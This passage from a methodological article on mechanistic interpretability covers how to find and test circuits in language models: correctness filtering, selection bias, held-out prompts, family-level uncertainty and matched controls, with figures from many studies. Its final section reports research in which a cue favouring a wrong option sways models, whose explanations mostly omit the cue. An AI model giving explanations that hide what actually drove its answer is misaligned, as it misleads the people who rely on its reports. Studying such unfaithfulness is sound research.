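Researchers normally use the right answers for this, which would be 66 and 22 in the example. When a model is mostly wrong, this finds the neurons that would produce the right answer, whether or not the model relies on them. So de Varda and colleagues used the model's own answers. If a model completed the English version with "sixty-four", they looked for the neurons that produced "sixty-four". They excluded problems where the model gave the same answer to both versions.

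| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit (Jaccard) | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlaps are small but well above chance. Two circuits of equal size share about a quarter of their neurons at a Jaccard index of 0.145, and about 13% at 0.069. Two random sets that each contain 1% of the network's neurons would share about 1% of their members.

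The researchers also studied which individual problems each model solved. For each verbal problem, they added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the numeric circuit and called the total the problem's loading. Solved problems had significantly higher loadings in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

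Actual patching supported these estimates. Copying the numeric circuit's activations from the original problem into the sign-flipped one restored more of the model's preference on problems the model had solved than on those it had not. This held in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, significantly in 32 of them. The correlation between solving a problem and the amount of preference restored was much weaker for random neurons from the same layers.

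The test of mastery used one model, Llama-3.1-8B. From a new pool of 20,000 problems, de Varda and colleagues drew 1,600 numeric problems that the model had solved and 400 that it had not, and built a circuit from each group and another from all 2,000. Loading on the circuit from solved problems correlated with correctness at 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. For the circuit from failed problems, the figures were −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10, which the researchers describe as no prediction. (With 2,000 problems per format, a correlation of 0.1 is unlikely to be chance, so "very little" may be more accurate.)

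The comparison is slightly uneven because averages over the 400 failed problems are noisier than averages over the 1,600 solved ones. A circuit from 400 solved problems would have been a better match. Still, the result suggests that failed problems aren't a good place to search, even when the search uses the model's own answers. Including a minority of failures seems to do little harm, since the circuit from all 2,000 problems did as well as the one from solved problems alone.

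The model's success also mattered more than the format. When the researchers fixed accuracy at 80% in every format, a circuit found in any one format predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53 in the same model.

The model almost always got a verbal problem wrong when the problem barely engaged the numeric circuit. With high engagement, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. Low engagement predicted failure so reliably partly because failure was common, with the median model getting 93% of the Italian problems wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness about as well as circuit engagement did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian.

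These results are evidence of reuse only at the level of shared importance. They show that the same neurons matter for prompts in digits and in words, and that a model is more often right when this overlap occurs. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that finding shared neurons doesn't establish which algorithm those neurons carry out.

### What filtering on success costs

A candidate found on mastered prompts may describe only how the model handles easy problems. Any claim about it therefore applies only to prompts like those that passed the filter, until further tests extend it.

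Filtering can also create differences between groups of prompts. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyses this for written reasoning, where researchers often keep only correctly answered problems before asking whether the model relied on its written steps. The same argument applies to circuits. Suppose that 50 of 100 prompts offer a shortcut that always works, and that the reasoning mechanism works on half of the prompts with a shortcut and half of those without. A model that can use either route gets 75 prompts right, including all 50 with a shortcut. The mechanism worked on 25 of those 50, and on all 25 of the correct prompts without a shortcut. A researcher comparing only the correct prompts would conclude that the mechanism works twice as often on prompts without a shortcut, even though it worked equally often on both kinds before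 filtering.

Difficulty causes a similar distortion. At the median accuracies in the arithmetic study, keeping only the problems the model solves would leave about 1,750 numeric problems but only 136 Italian ones, and those 136 are probably the easiest. Comparing the two groups would therefore mix the effects of language and difficulty. Yang and colleagues had the same problem when comparing models, and calculated their scores only on questions that were usable for every model. The equivalent here is to keep only the problems the model solves in every format, even though this leaves a small sample.

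Control prompts, those on which an intervention should have little effect, must pass the same filter. Researchers also have to apply it before they intervene, because dropping prompts afterwards would let the results affect which prompts are included. Prompts that pass may still differ in how easily an intervention overturns the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a circuit that kept 2% of the connections in a Llama model answering science questions. It preserved 80.0% of the model's correct answers overall, but only 46.7% of those whose margins over the next-best option were as narrow as the margins on the model's errors. If control prompts have wide margins and test prompts have narrow ones, equal damage to both will look specific to the test prompts. Researchers can avoid this by matching control and test prompts on logit difference as well as correctness.

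Readers can judge how far the claim extends if a paper reports what its filter removed. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) lists how many prompts survive each stage. For one model on the HARP problems, 4,726 prompts had complete reasoning, 4,360 of those needed the reasoning, and 3,578 of those had correct answers. Biran and colleagues also report that, for LLaMA 3 70B, 70,334 of 82,020 questions passed the shortcut filter. After further checks and sampling, they studied 656 that the model got right and 595 that it got wrong.

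Prompts the model fails on are still useful once the candidate mechanism is fixed. Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing prompts into successes and errors in advance and reporting each group separately. The proposed mechanism should then predict what happened on the errors. If the model didn't use the candidate on those prompts, the candidate's components should have little effect there. If other components outweighed it, as in the bracket task, strengthening the candidate should correct some answers.

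A third possibility is that the mechanism finished too late. Biran and colleagues studied two-step questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each step separately. In 41% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model, they could decode the intermediate answer, such as "John Lennon", from the model's activations. They then copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model more layers in which to finish. This produced the right answer for up to 66% of the failed questions, but that figure is an upper limit because it counts a question as repaired if any of the many combinations of layers worked.

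## Testing the frozen candidate on held-out prompts

Researchers can't confirm a candidate with the same prompts they used to find it. A search scores each component on a sample of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats such a score as an estimate of the component's average effect over every prompt the researcher might have used. The paper reports that even exact patching effects vary widely between prompts from one task, and that small changes to the sample can produce a very different circuit. A high score therefore reflects luck with the sample as well as any real effect. Researchers remove this luck by testing the candidate on held-out prompts, which played no part in choosing it or any setting of the test.

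### Why scores on the selection prompts are too high

Suppose a model has 400 heads and none of them affects the task. Researchers estimate each head's effect from 100 prompts, with a standard error of 0.1 logits, and keep the ten heads with the highest estimates. The estimates follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the top 2.5% of a bell curve lies on average about 2.3 standard errors above its centre. The ten heads therefore appear to have an average effect of 0.23 logits. On 100 new prompts, their expected average effect is zero.

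A significance test on the selection prompts would not reveal the problem. If the errors are independent, the average of ten estimates has a standard error of about 0.03 logits, so 0.23 is about seven standard errors above zero. That calculation assumes the ten heads were chosen in advance, but they were chosen because their estimates were high. Selecting on 10,000 prompts would shrink the false effect to 0.023 logits, but it would still be about seven standard errors above zero.

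Selection also exaggerates real effects. If the true effects vary between heads as much as the errors do, about half of a top head's apparent effect is luck. So some decline on new prompts is normal and isn't evidence against reuse. Researchers can measure this decline by first testing the candidate on new prompts of the same kind as the selection prompts. That result is the right baseline for tests with new wording or a new task.

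Held-out prompts don't remove every false positive, though. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) ranked the 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B by their effect on the diagnosis codes the model assigned to hospital notes. As a check, it applied the same procedure at places in the text where the model wasn't making a decision. Even after correction for multiple testing, 309 heads had positive effects there and 282 had negative ones. When it compared one half of these places with the other half, no head stood out. This suggests that the 591 effects were stable properties of heads that matter almost everywhere, so they would reappear on new prompts. Excluding them requires matched controls as well as held-out prompts.

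### What can differ between selection and test

Suppose researchers chose a candidate using prompts such as "Nine months after June comes the month of". Held-out prompts can differ from these in several ways, listed below roughly from the easiest test for the candidate to the hardest.

| What is new | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | "Five months after February comes the month of" | The components matter throughout this template |
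| Wording | "Counting forward nine months from June gives" | Their importance doesn't depend on one sentence |
| Premise order | "From June, counting forward nine months gives" | It doesn't depend on which fact comes first |
| Answer format | "Nine months after June comes month number" | They do more than produce the names of months |
| Subject matter | "A patient who begins nine months of treatment in June finishes in" | They matter when the calendar problem is part of another topic |
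| Task | "Nine hours after six o'clock, a clock shows" | Calendar and clock problems share some step, possibly the addition |

If the frozen candidate succeeds on held-out prompts, this rules out only explanations that depend on something the researchers changed in those prompts. Even success on a new task shows only that the candidate is important for both tasks, since it may perform a different computation in each.

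The ordering in the table is only a guide. In GPT-2 Small, swapping the order of two names changed the circuit for indirect object identification more than rewording the sentence did, but in Pythia-160M, rewording changed it more. Changing several things at once is a more demanding test, but if the candidate fails, researchers can't tell which change was responsible, so it makes sense to test the changes separately as well as together.

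### Frozen and reselected candidates

When researchers move to a new prompt family, they can intervene on the components they have already chosen (the frozen candidate), or they can search again and test the components they find. Only testing the frozen candidate shows whether the same components matter in both families. If the model used a different shortcut for each family, separate searches could find both shortcuts, and each could pass a test on new prompts from its own family.

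In Saha Roy's study, one set of 40 heads restored nearly as much of the model's choice on hospital notes as heads ranked separately for each note. The gap was at most 0.04, where 1 is full restoration, which suggests that the same heads mattered for many patients. Saha Roy also ranked heads on development data for legal documents and for programming tasks. On fresh examples, these heads restored more than random heads did, by 0.43 for the legal documents and 0.35 for the programming tasks. These results show that the ranking procedure works in other subjects, but not that the heads that mattered for hospital notes also matter for legal documents and programming tasks.

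If researchers cross-validate by leaving out one prompt family at a time and using the rest to select components, each round may test a different set of components. The average result then describes the selection procedure rather than any one candidate.

A frozen candidate can also fail when the model does reuse its mechanism, because the search may have kept only one of several interchangeable routes. If a second search on the held-out prompts finds components that also work on the original family, redundancy is a better explanation than separate mechanisms. The study of word frequency in Pythia models found this pattern.

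### Computing uncertainty over prompt families

Prompts built from one template share a sentence structure, an answer format and often a subject, so a candidate that happens to suit the template will probably do well on most of them. A thousand such prompts therefore provide much less evidence about how the candidate will do on new wordings than a thousand independently written ones.

Suppose researchers ablate a frozen candidate on 250 prompts from each of four families, and the logit difference falls by an average of 2.0, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. The overall average is 1.1. If prompts within a family have a standard deviation of 1, treating all 1,000 prompts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.02 to 1.18 for the average effect over these four families. Treating each family's average as one observation gives a 95% interval of −0.24 to 2.44, which includes zero,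 for the average effect to expect across other families of the same kind.

Adding prompts to the same four families would hardly help. With *F* families of *n* prompts each, the variance of the overall average is

τ²/*F* + σ²/(*Fn*)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects between families and σ² is the variance between prompts within a family. A larger *n* shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny in this example. Twelve families with the same spread would give an interval of about 0.57 to 1.63, even if each had fewer prompts.

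### From counting symbols to weighing reports

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen tested frozen heads against many of these differences. Each of their selection prompts for Pythia-410M contained a list of 200 Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. The researchers measured how much the logit difference between the two words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and called this change the count effect.

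For each of four orderings of the letters, they searched the model's 384 heads for a set of up to 12 that removed the count effect when ablated and reproduced it when patched. They then froze each set and tested it on three new pairs of counts, such as 25 and 175.

| Ordering | Heads chosen | Count effect removed, original counts | Count effect removed, new counts | Removed by random heads from the same layers, original counts |
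|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 83.2% | 2.0% |
| Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 61.2% | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| Shuffled | about 7 | 86.6% | 78.6% | 6.9% |

The headline results, which range from 65.5% to 91.6%, mostly come from prompts that were also used to select the candidate. A prompt with 50 Bs followed by 150 Cs can be written only one way, so the selection and evaluation batches for that ordering repeat the same prompt. The same is true when the Cs come first or the letters alternate. Li, Khargonekar and Shen acknowledge this and do not report confidence intervals over prompts for those orderings. The results on new counts are better evidence of generalisation, although one of the three new pairs of counts reuses 150.

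The shuffled ordering provides different prompts, and the researchers used it to check for selection bias. They randomly swapped the high-count and low-count labels within matched pairs of prompts, then repeated the whole search. In 99 repetitions, the search never found a set that scored as well on the evaluation prompts as the real one. An equally intensive search would therefore be unlikely to match the real result if the effect did not exist.

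Transfer between orderings was uneven. The researchers scored patching so that 1 meant reproducing the count effect exactly, 0 meant doing no better than leaving the model alone, and a negative score meant doing worse. Heads chosen with Cs first scored 0.958 on prompts with Bs first, but the reverse transfer scored only 0.129. This may be partly because the search chose 12 heads with Cs first and only one with Bs first. Yet when every set had eight heads, transfer scores still ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. When only the wording of the request changed, frozen sets scored between 0.70 and 0.96.

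The results also depended on the answer words. Heads chosen for their effect on "various" and "successful" removed 77.2% of the count effect on "yes" and "no", compared with 81.2% for heads reselected for those words. For "cat" and "dog", the frozen heads removed only 38.2%, while reselected heads removed 64.2%. The sets could differ in size, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of keeping the original selection. Still, the reselected results alone would overstate how widely the model uses the original heads. In a broader scan of 256 random word pairs across the four orderings, the frozen sets met the researchers' thresholds for both removal and patching in only 6% of cases.

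The most ambitious test used ordinary sentences instead of letters. Each prompt gave 16 reports about an item, such as "the item is valid" or "the item is not invalid", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Each state word appeared eight times in the reports, so the model couldn't answer by comparing their counts. Pythia-410M answered 77.2% of the questions correctly.

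Li, Khargonekar and Shen ablated eight heads chosen using only letter prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answer words, with a separate set of heads for each order of the two words. Accuracy on the language task fell by 8.2 percentage points on average, about half the 15.2-point drop from ablating eight heads chosen on other prompts of that task. Ablating random sets of eight heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points.

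This is good evidence that the heads matter for more than lists of letters. But the answer format didn't change, and the researchers caution that the shared heads could be weighing evidence or merely producing "yes" and "no". The weak transfer to "cat" and "dog" suggests that some of the heads' influence depends on the answer words. Prompting the model to name the better-supported state would help separate these explanations.

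The model also did not master the language task. Each question had two versions, with the two states swapped, and the model answered both correctly only 60.4% of the time. A larger follow-up in the same work used new report wordings and three models, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2. Ablating the frozen heads lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 8.6 points, but the researchers chose the heads with only one random seed. They give no confidence intervals for the drops in accuracy in either experiment.

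### An earlier circuit on changed prompts

An older test of this kind concerns the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the circuit's algorithm in *Interpretability in the Wild* as finding the names in a sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. They knew that the task was harder for the model when the correct name was repeated as well, but they left the circuit's behaviour on such prompts to future work.

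Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated that question in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by inserting sentences that repeated the right answer, such as "Mary was happy" in a prompt where John and Mary go to the store and John gives someone a drink. Both names now occur twice, so the proposed algorithm should discard both. They ran the original circuit with everything outside it replaced by average activations, and compared it with the full model on 200 prompts of each kind.

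| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Right name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit appeared to solve the harder prompts better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the circuit was tested. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition receive information about both repeated names. The circuit keeps only the connection from the second "John", because no other name is repeated in the original prompts. The test averaged out the remaining connections, which singled out "John" as the name to reject and so supplied part of the answer.

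The frozen circuit still gave the right answer, but a circuit is meant to reproduce the model's behaviour, so a ratio of 2.586 is as much a failure as a ratio well below 1. When Nainani and colleagues searched again on the changed prompts, the two new circuits contained all the original components and 92% and 85% of the original connections. They concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well by adding inputs. That is a reasonable explanation of the overlap, but it rests on reselected circuits, and the frozen one did not reproduce the model's behaviour.

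In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) are less optimistic than earlier researchers about finding one circuit for a whole task. They argue that a complete circuit may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They searched for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts built from several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. Circuits also differed between templates in the name task and in a task that requires a later year, and in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M.

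Their evidence also comes mainly from reselected circuits, so redundancy could account for some of the differences. But they give one example of a transferred circuit failing badly. A circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs when they patched it on another.

### What averages hide

A candidate that works on 95% of prompts and fails completely on the rest can have the same average score as one that falls slightly short on every prompt. If the failures are all on one kind of prompt, the model may be using a different mechanism for those prompts.

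uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such failures in three published circuits. They measured how far each circuit's output probabilities were from the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For the name circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with values from prompts that had different names but the same place and object. The average divergence was 0.59 and the 99th percentile was 2.49, but the worst case reached 8.83. When the replacement prompts could also mention other places and objects, the average rose to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64.

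The worst prompts look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives a necklace to someone. The model preferred "Stephen" as the next word, and the circuit strongly preferred "Jacob". In seven of the ten worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for matched places and objects, the gift was a kiss or a necklace, two of the dataset's eight possible gifts. All ten also used the "had a lot of fun" wording. The researchers suggest that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit. They leave a mechanistic explanation to later work and note that some other objects, and some combinations of object and place, also gave poor results.

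A circuit that completes a range of years with a later year was much more reliable. Its worst divergence was 0.60 when the replacement prompts had the same event and century, so large hidden failures aren't inevitable.

An extreme score on one prompt can also come from the normalisation rather than a failure of the circuit. Wu and colleagues found a prompt on which a circuit's normalised error reached 20, even though most prompts from the same template had low errors. Such scores usually arose because the divisor, the full model's effect, was close to zero. This doesn't explain the name circuit's failures, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence involves no such division and the circuit ranked a different name higher. Reporting the raw logits beside any normalised score lets readers distinguish a small divisor from a circuit failure.

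Researchers can calculate how many prompts they need to expose rare failures. If a candidate fails on at least 5% of prompts, a random sample of 59 will include at least one failure with a probability of about 95%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is roughly 0.05. This calculation assumes the prompts are independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a million pairs by combining 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement activations, but for this purpose they counted the pairs as 1,000 independent samples.

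## Matched controls: ruling out generic importance, format and disruption

Removing a candidate can lower accuracy on held-out calendar problems even if the candidate does no calendar reasoning. Its components may matter for almost everything the model does, or they may handle the wording or answer format that the problems share. Removing them may also disrupt the model, as any edit of that size would.

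Held-out prompts can't rule out these rival explanations, so researchers also use matched controls, which resemble the test in every respect thought to matter except the one the claim is about. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues that each kind of evidence needs a control designed to rule out its own rival explanation, because a control that rules out one may not rule out another.

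| Rival explanation | Control | What should match |
|---|---|---|
| The components matter for almost everything | Remove other components | Number, type, layer and, more strictly, effect on unrelated prompts |
| The components handle wording or format | Use prompts that lack the reasoning step | Words, length, answer format and difficulty |
| The fitting procedure would find an influential direction anyway | Edit along a direction fitted to shuffled labels | Procedure, location and size of the edit |
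| Any foreign activation would change the answer | Patch from a prompt without the relevant information | Length and position |

### Components that matter for almost everything

To test for general importance, researchers remove other components and compare the damage. Those components should match the candidate's in type and layer as well as number. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are 4% of all attention heads and MLP blocks, but they made up 26% to 49% of the task circuits that Li and Subramani found with one scoring method. A random set of the same size would consist almost entirely of heads, and removing a head is usually a smaller change than removing a whole MLP block. Layer matters because removing an early component affects every later layer. The test that moved heads from letter counts to written reports therefore used random heads from the candidate's layers.

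Some models are also more fragile than others. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts attention heads by role, such as retrieving facts, and compares removing 8 to 64 heads from each role with removing random heads that have none of these roles. In Qwen3, removing heads with a role consistently did much more damage than removing random heads, but in Mistral both sharply reduced accuracy. Without the random-head comparison, the Mistral result would have looked like evidence for the proposed roles.

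Li and Subramani matched their random control in number and type, but not in layer. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and the easy and hard sections of ARC, a set of school science questions. They used five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B.

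For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these per-example circuits. They then set the circuit's activations to zero on 200 held-out examples and subtracted the damage done by the control:

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the untouched model

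Suppose a model answers 90% of problems correctly, 70% without a random set of components that matches the circuit in number and type, and 25% without the circuit. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 65 points, but removing the random components lowers it by 20. The circuit's necessity score is therefore (70 − 25)/90 = 0.5.

A second test replaces the random components with the circuits of other tasks, which are sets of components that matter for something:

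specificity gap = loss on task A without A's circuit − average loss on task A without another task's circuit

They repeated both tests on individual MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks, using two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts, and RelP is the alternative to gradients mentioned earlier. "Recurrence" below is the share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit.

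| Pieces | Scoring method | Median recurrence | Mean necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, the circuits of heads and blocks scored well on necessity but had almost no specificity. Both results can be true because the controls rule out different explanations. If a few components matter for every task, they will be in every task's circuit. The random control can't include them because it is drawn from components outside the circuit. Removing the circuit will then do more damage than removing the control, even if the circuit does nothing particular to the task. So a high necessity score against a control matched in number and type shows that the circuit contains important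 components, but they may be just as important for other tasks.

The match was also limited in the Gemma models. On average, the EAP-IG circuit for a single example contained 20 to 24 of their 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. That leaves too few blocks outside the circuit to build a control with the same composition, so the necessity scores for these models probably overstate the circuits' advantage over a fair control. The Gemma models also account for nearly all of the 5.4-point gap under RelP. Their gaps were 13.1 and 13.7 points, while those in the other three models were between −1.0 and 1.1.

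The researchers learned little from the true-or-false logic task. The models scored between 57% and 88% on questions with two possible answers, and a model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

Li and Subramani found the same pattern with slightly larger gaps when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. For heads and blocks, the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points under the two scoring methods, and for neurons they were 36.1 and 30.7.

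The average gap is small, but addition is an exception. Li and Subramani took the components that appeared in every example's circuit and separated those shared by two tasks from those exclusive to one. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components damaged other tasks at least as much as their own. Removing addition's exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. A circuit of heads and blocks can therefore contain a task-specific part, even when removing the whole circuit damages every task.

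In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attends mainly to the start-of-text token, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. Li and Subramani treat this as preliminary evidence that the shared components are general-purpose, although they did not analyse what the MLP blocks do.

A stricter control would match general importance directly. Researchers could measure how much each component affects unrelated prompts, then compare the candidate mechanism's components with others that have similar effects on those prompts. The unrelated prompts should be ones that the researchers expect not to need the reasoning step under study. If some do need it, the mechanism's components will look more generally important than they are, and the researchers will compare them with the wrong controls.

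### How the size of the pieces affects apparent reuse

Two tasks can share an MLP block while using different neurons inside it, so heads and blocks recur across tasks partly because they are larger than neurons. These results don't establish that models reuse heads and MLP blocks, or that they don't reuse neurons.

The 3.9% figure for neurons corresponds to roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons per example, since the top 10% contains about 23,000 to 35,000, depending on the model. Removing the recurring neurons lowered accuracy more than the control did, and the difference was about half the original accuracy. Low recurrence is compatible with reuse because a model could use the same thousand neurons for a step on every example while thousands of others represent the particular words and numbers.

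But the recurring parts of a circuit may represent the sentence template. Li and Subramani also searched Gemma 2 2B for circuits made of learned features. Overall, these resembled the neuron circuits. Their recurrence was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and the specificity gap was similar. On indirect object identification, removing the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own top 10% of features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

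The specificity of the neuron circuits is ambiguous for the same reason. Each task has its own prompt format, so a neuron that responds to the layout of addition problems would look as specific to addition as a neuron that does the addition. Smaller components separate the tasks better, but the separation could still come from format rather than reasoning.

A claim of reuse should therefore specify the size of the shared components, and researchers should test it at more than one size. If the same neurons within a shared MLP block matter for both calendar and clock problems, that is stronger evidence of reuse than the shared block alone. If different neurons matter, the shared block provides little support for reuse. Li and Subramani tested small models on tasks that did not require writing out several steps, so the results may differ in larger models or on longer problems.

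### Prompts with the same wording or format

Researchers separate reasoning from format by keeping the candidate fixed and changing the prompt. Suppose a candidate adds the two numbers in calendar problems, as in the earlier nine-month lease example.

| Prompt | Answer | What it shares with the first prompt | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A lease signed in June runs for nine months, so it ends in" | "March" | | Damage |
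| "A lease signed in June runs for nine months, and it starts in" | "June" | Most of the words, the length and an answer that is a month | Little or none |
| "Of June, March and August, the first in alphabetical order is" | "August" | An answer that is a month and, if well chosen, similar difficulty | Little or none |
| "6 plus 9 equals" | "15" | The addition | Damage |

A component that only carries the word "June" or raises the logits of months should matter for the prompt about when the lease starts. But that prompt is easy, so its answer may survive disruption that would change the answer to a harder one. The alphabetical problem needs a different step and is a harder comparison if it matches the lease problem in accuracy and logit difference. The plain sum needs the addition but has no lease, month name or calendar, so a component that does the addition in the lease problem should matter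 there too if the model reuses it.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, built real prompts along these lines. In one task, a model had to calculate "2 * 1 + 3". In another, it had to spell out the expression as "two times one plus three". In a third, it had to do the calculation when the expression was given in words. They used 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task to search five models of up to 8 billion parameters for the connections that mattered for each task.

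Calculation circuits were similar whether the problem used numerals or words, but the circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out differed. We would expect this if the circuits depend on what the model has to do with the expression. However, the main experiments scored only the first token of each answer. For spelling out, that token is "two", which the model can produce by translating the first numeral. Calculating the result is probably harder, so difficulty may explain part of the difference.

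The researchers also compared two tasks that both require working out structure. One asked which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other asked for a particular word based on the grammatical structure of a short sentence. They found no causal interaction between the arithmetic and linguistic circuits, which is some evidence against the objection that the arithmetic circuits merely parse structured text.

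A control prompt has to be one the model can answer without the reasoning step being tested. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* compares components involved in judging with those involved in recalling facts. Questions that combined facts implicitly were a poor control, because the model also relied heavily on its judging components to answer them. Fill-in-the-blank facts worked better because they contain no claim to check. In the Gemma-3 family alone, removing the judging components did more damage on these prompts than removing random components of the same number and type.

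Format can mislead probes as well as circuit searches. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to classify 750 problems as deductive (applying rules), inductive (generalising from examples) or abductive (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probes were 100% accurate. But each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, so a probe could succeed by recognising the dataset. Another probe identified the dataset with 100% accuracy.

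Sahoo and colleagues then used linear regression to remove the part of the activations that could be predicted from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. The probes' accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

This fall was close to inevitable. Each reasoning type came from a single, separate dataset, so removing the average difference between datasets also removed the average difference between reasoning types. A linear probe would have had little left to use even if the model represented the three types perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may have removed information about reasoning, yet they interpret the result as proof that format explains the whole separation. Their design can only show that the original 100% was not evidence of separate reasoning mechanisms.

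Removing only the number of options and the response length would have been less drastic. Accuracy was still nearly perfect when the comparison was limited to the two datasets with four options, so the number of options cannot explain all of it. It is better to write each type of problem in every format, so that format and reasoning vary independently and researchers don't have to separate them afterwards.

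### Edits that would change the answer anyway

An edit can change the output just by pushing activations outside their normal range, so a common control adds random directions of the same length. Sahoo and colleagues edited activations along the direction from one reasoning type to another on up to 15 problems that the model had got wrong. The edits corrected 40.0% of these, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. That difference is about one problem, and five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

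Most random directions are a weak control because they have little to do with how the model's activations vary. Researchers can make the control more realistic by sampling directions with the same covariance as the activations, meaning how much each component varies and how the components vary together. Eftekharizadeh found that even this control can fail to rule out a misleading result.

The experiment tested whether a model reuses information from answering a question when it explains the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a cue, a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. The cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then explained their answers, and most explanations did not mention the expert. Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence that the cue still influenced how the models computed the explanations.

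In Llama-3.2-3B, fitted directions predicted differences between cues on new questions with an *R*² of 0.955 (1 would be perfect). Eftekharizadeh then erased the part of the activation along the direction and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved towards those for a different cue. They moved 0.28% as far as they did when the cue was actually changed. This effect was tiny but reliably above zero, and it exceeded the effect of the covariance-matched direction in all three repetitions.

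Eftekharizadeh next repeated the fitting procedure with shuffled labels, so the resulting direction no longer tracked which option the cue named. Erasing this direction produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. The preset rule required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50%, so the result failed. This is probably because the shuffled direction still comes from differences caused by changing the cue, whereas the covariance-matched direction reflects every way the activations vary between prompts. The shuffled direction can therefore capture the general effect of changing the cue without identifying the option.

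The shuffled control is imperfect, since shuffling the labels also changes which pairs of options the fit compares. The original effect was so small that we can't infer from this example how often the same control would overturn a larger one. Still, the result would have passed with the covariance-matched control alone.

Control edits also have to be similar in size to the edit being tested, and using directions of equal length does not ensure this. If an activation is (4, 1), erasing along the first axis removes 4 and erasing along the second removes 1, although both directions have length 1. More generally, erasing along a unit direction *v* changes an activation *h* by |⟨*h*, *v*⟩|, the length of *h*'s projection onto *v*.

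In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical shuffled-label edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the cue edit, so size doesn't explain the failure. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, a related edit passed the test against both controls, but the cue edits were about three times as large as the shuffled-label edits and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass but does not treat it as clean evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

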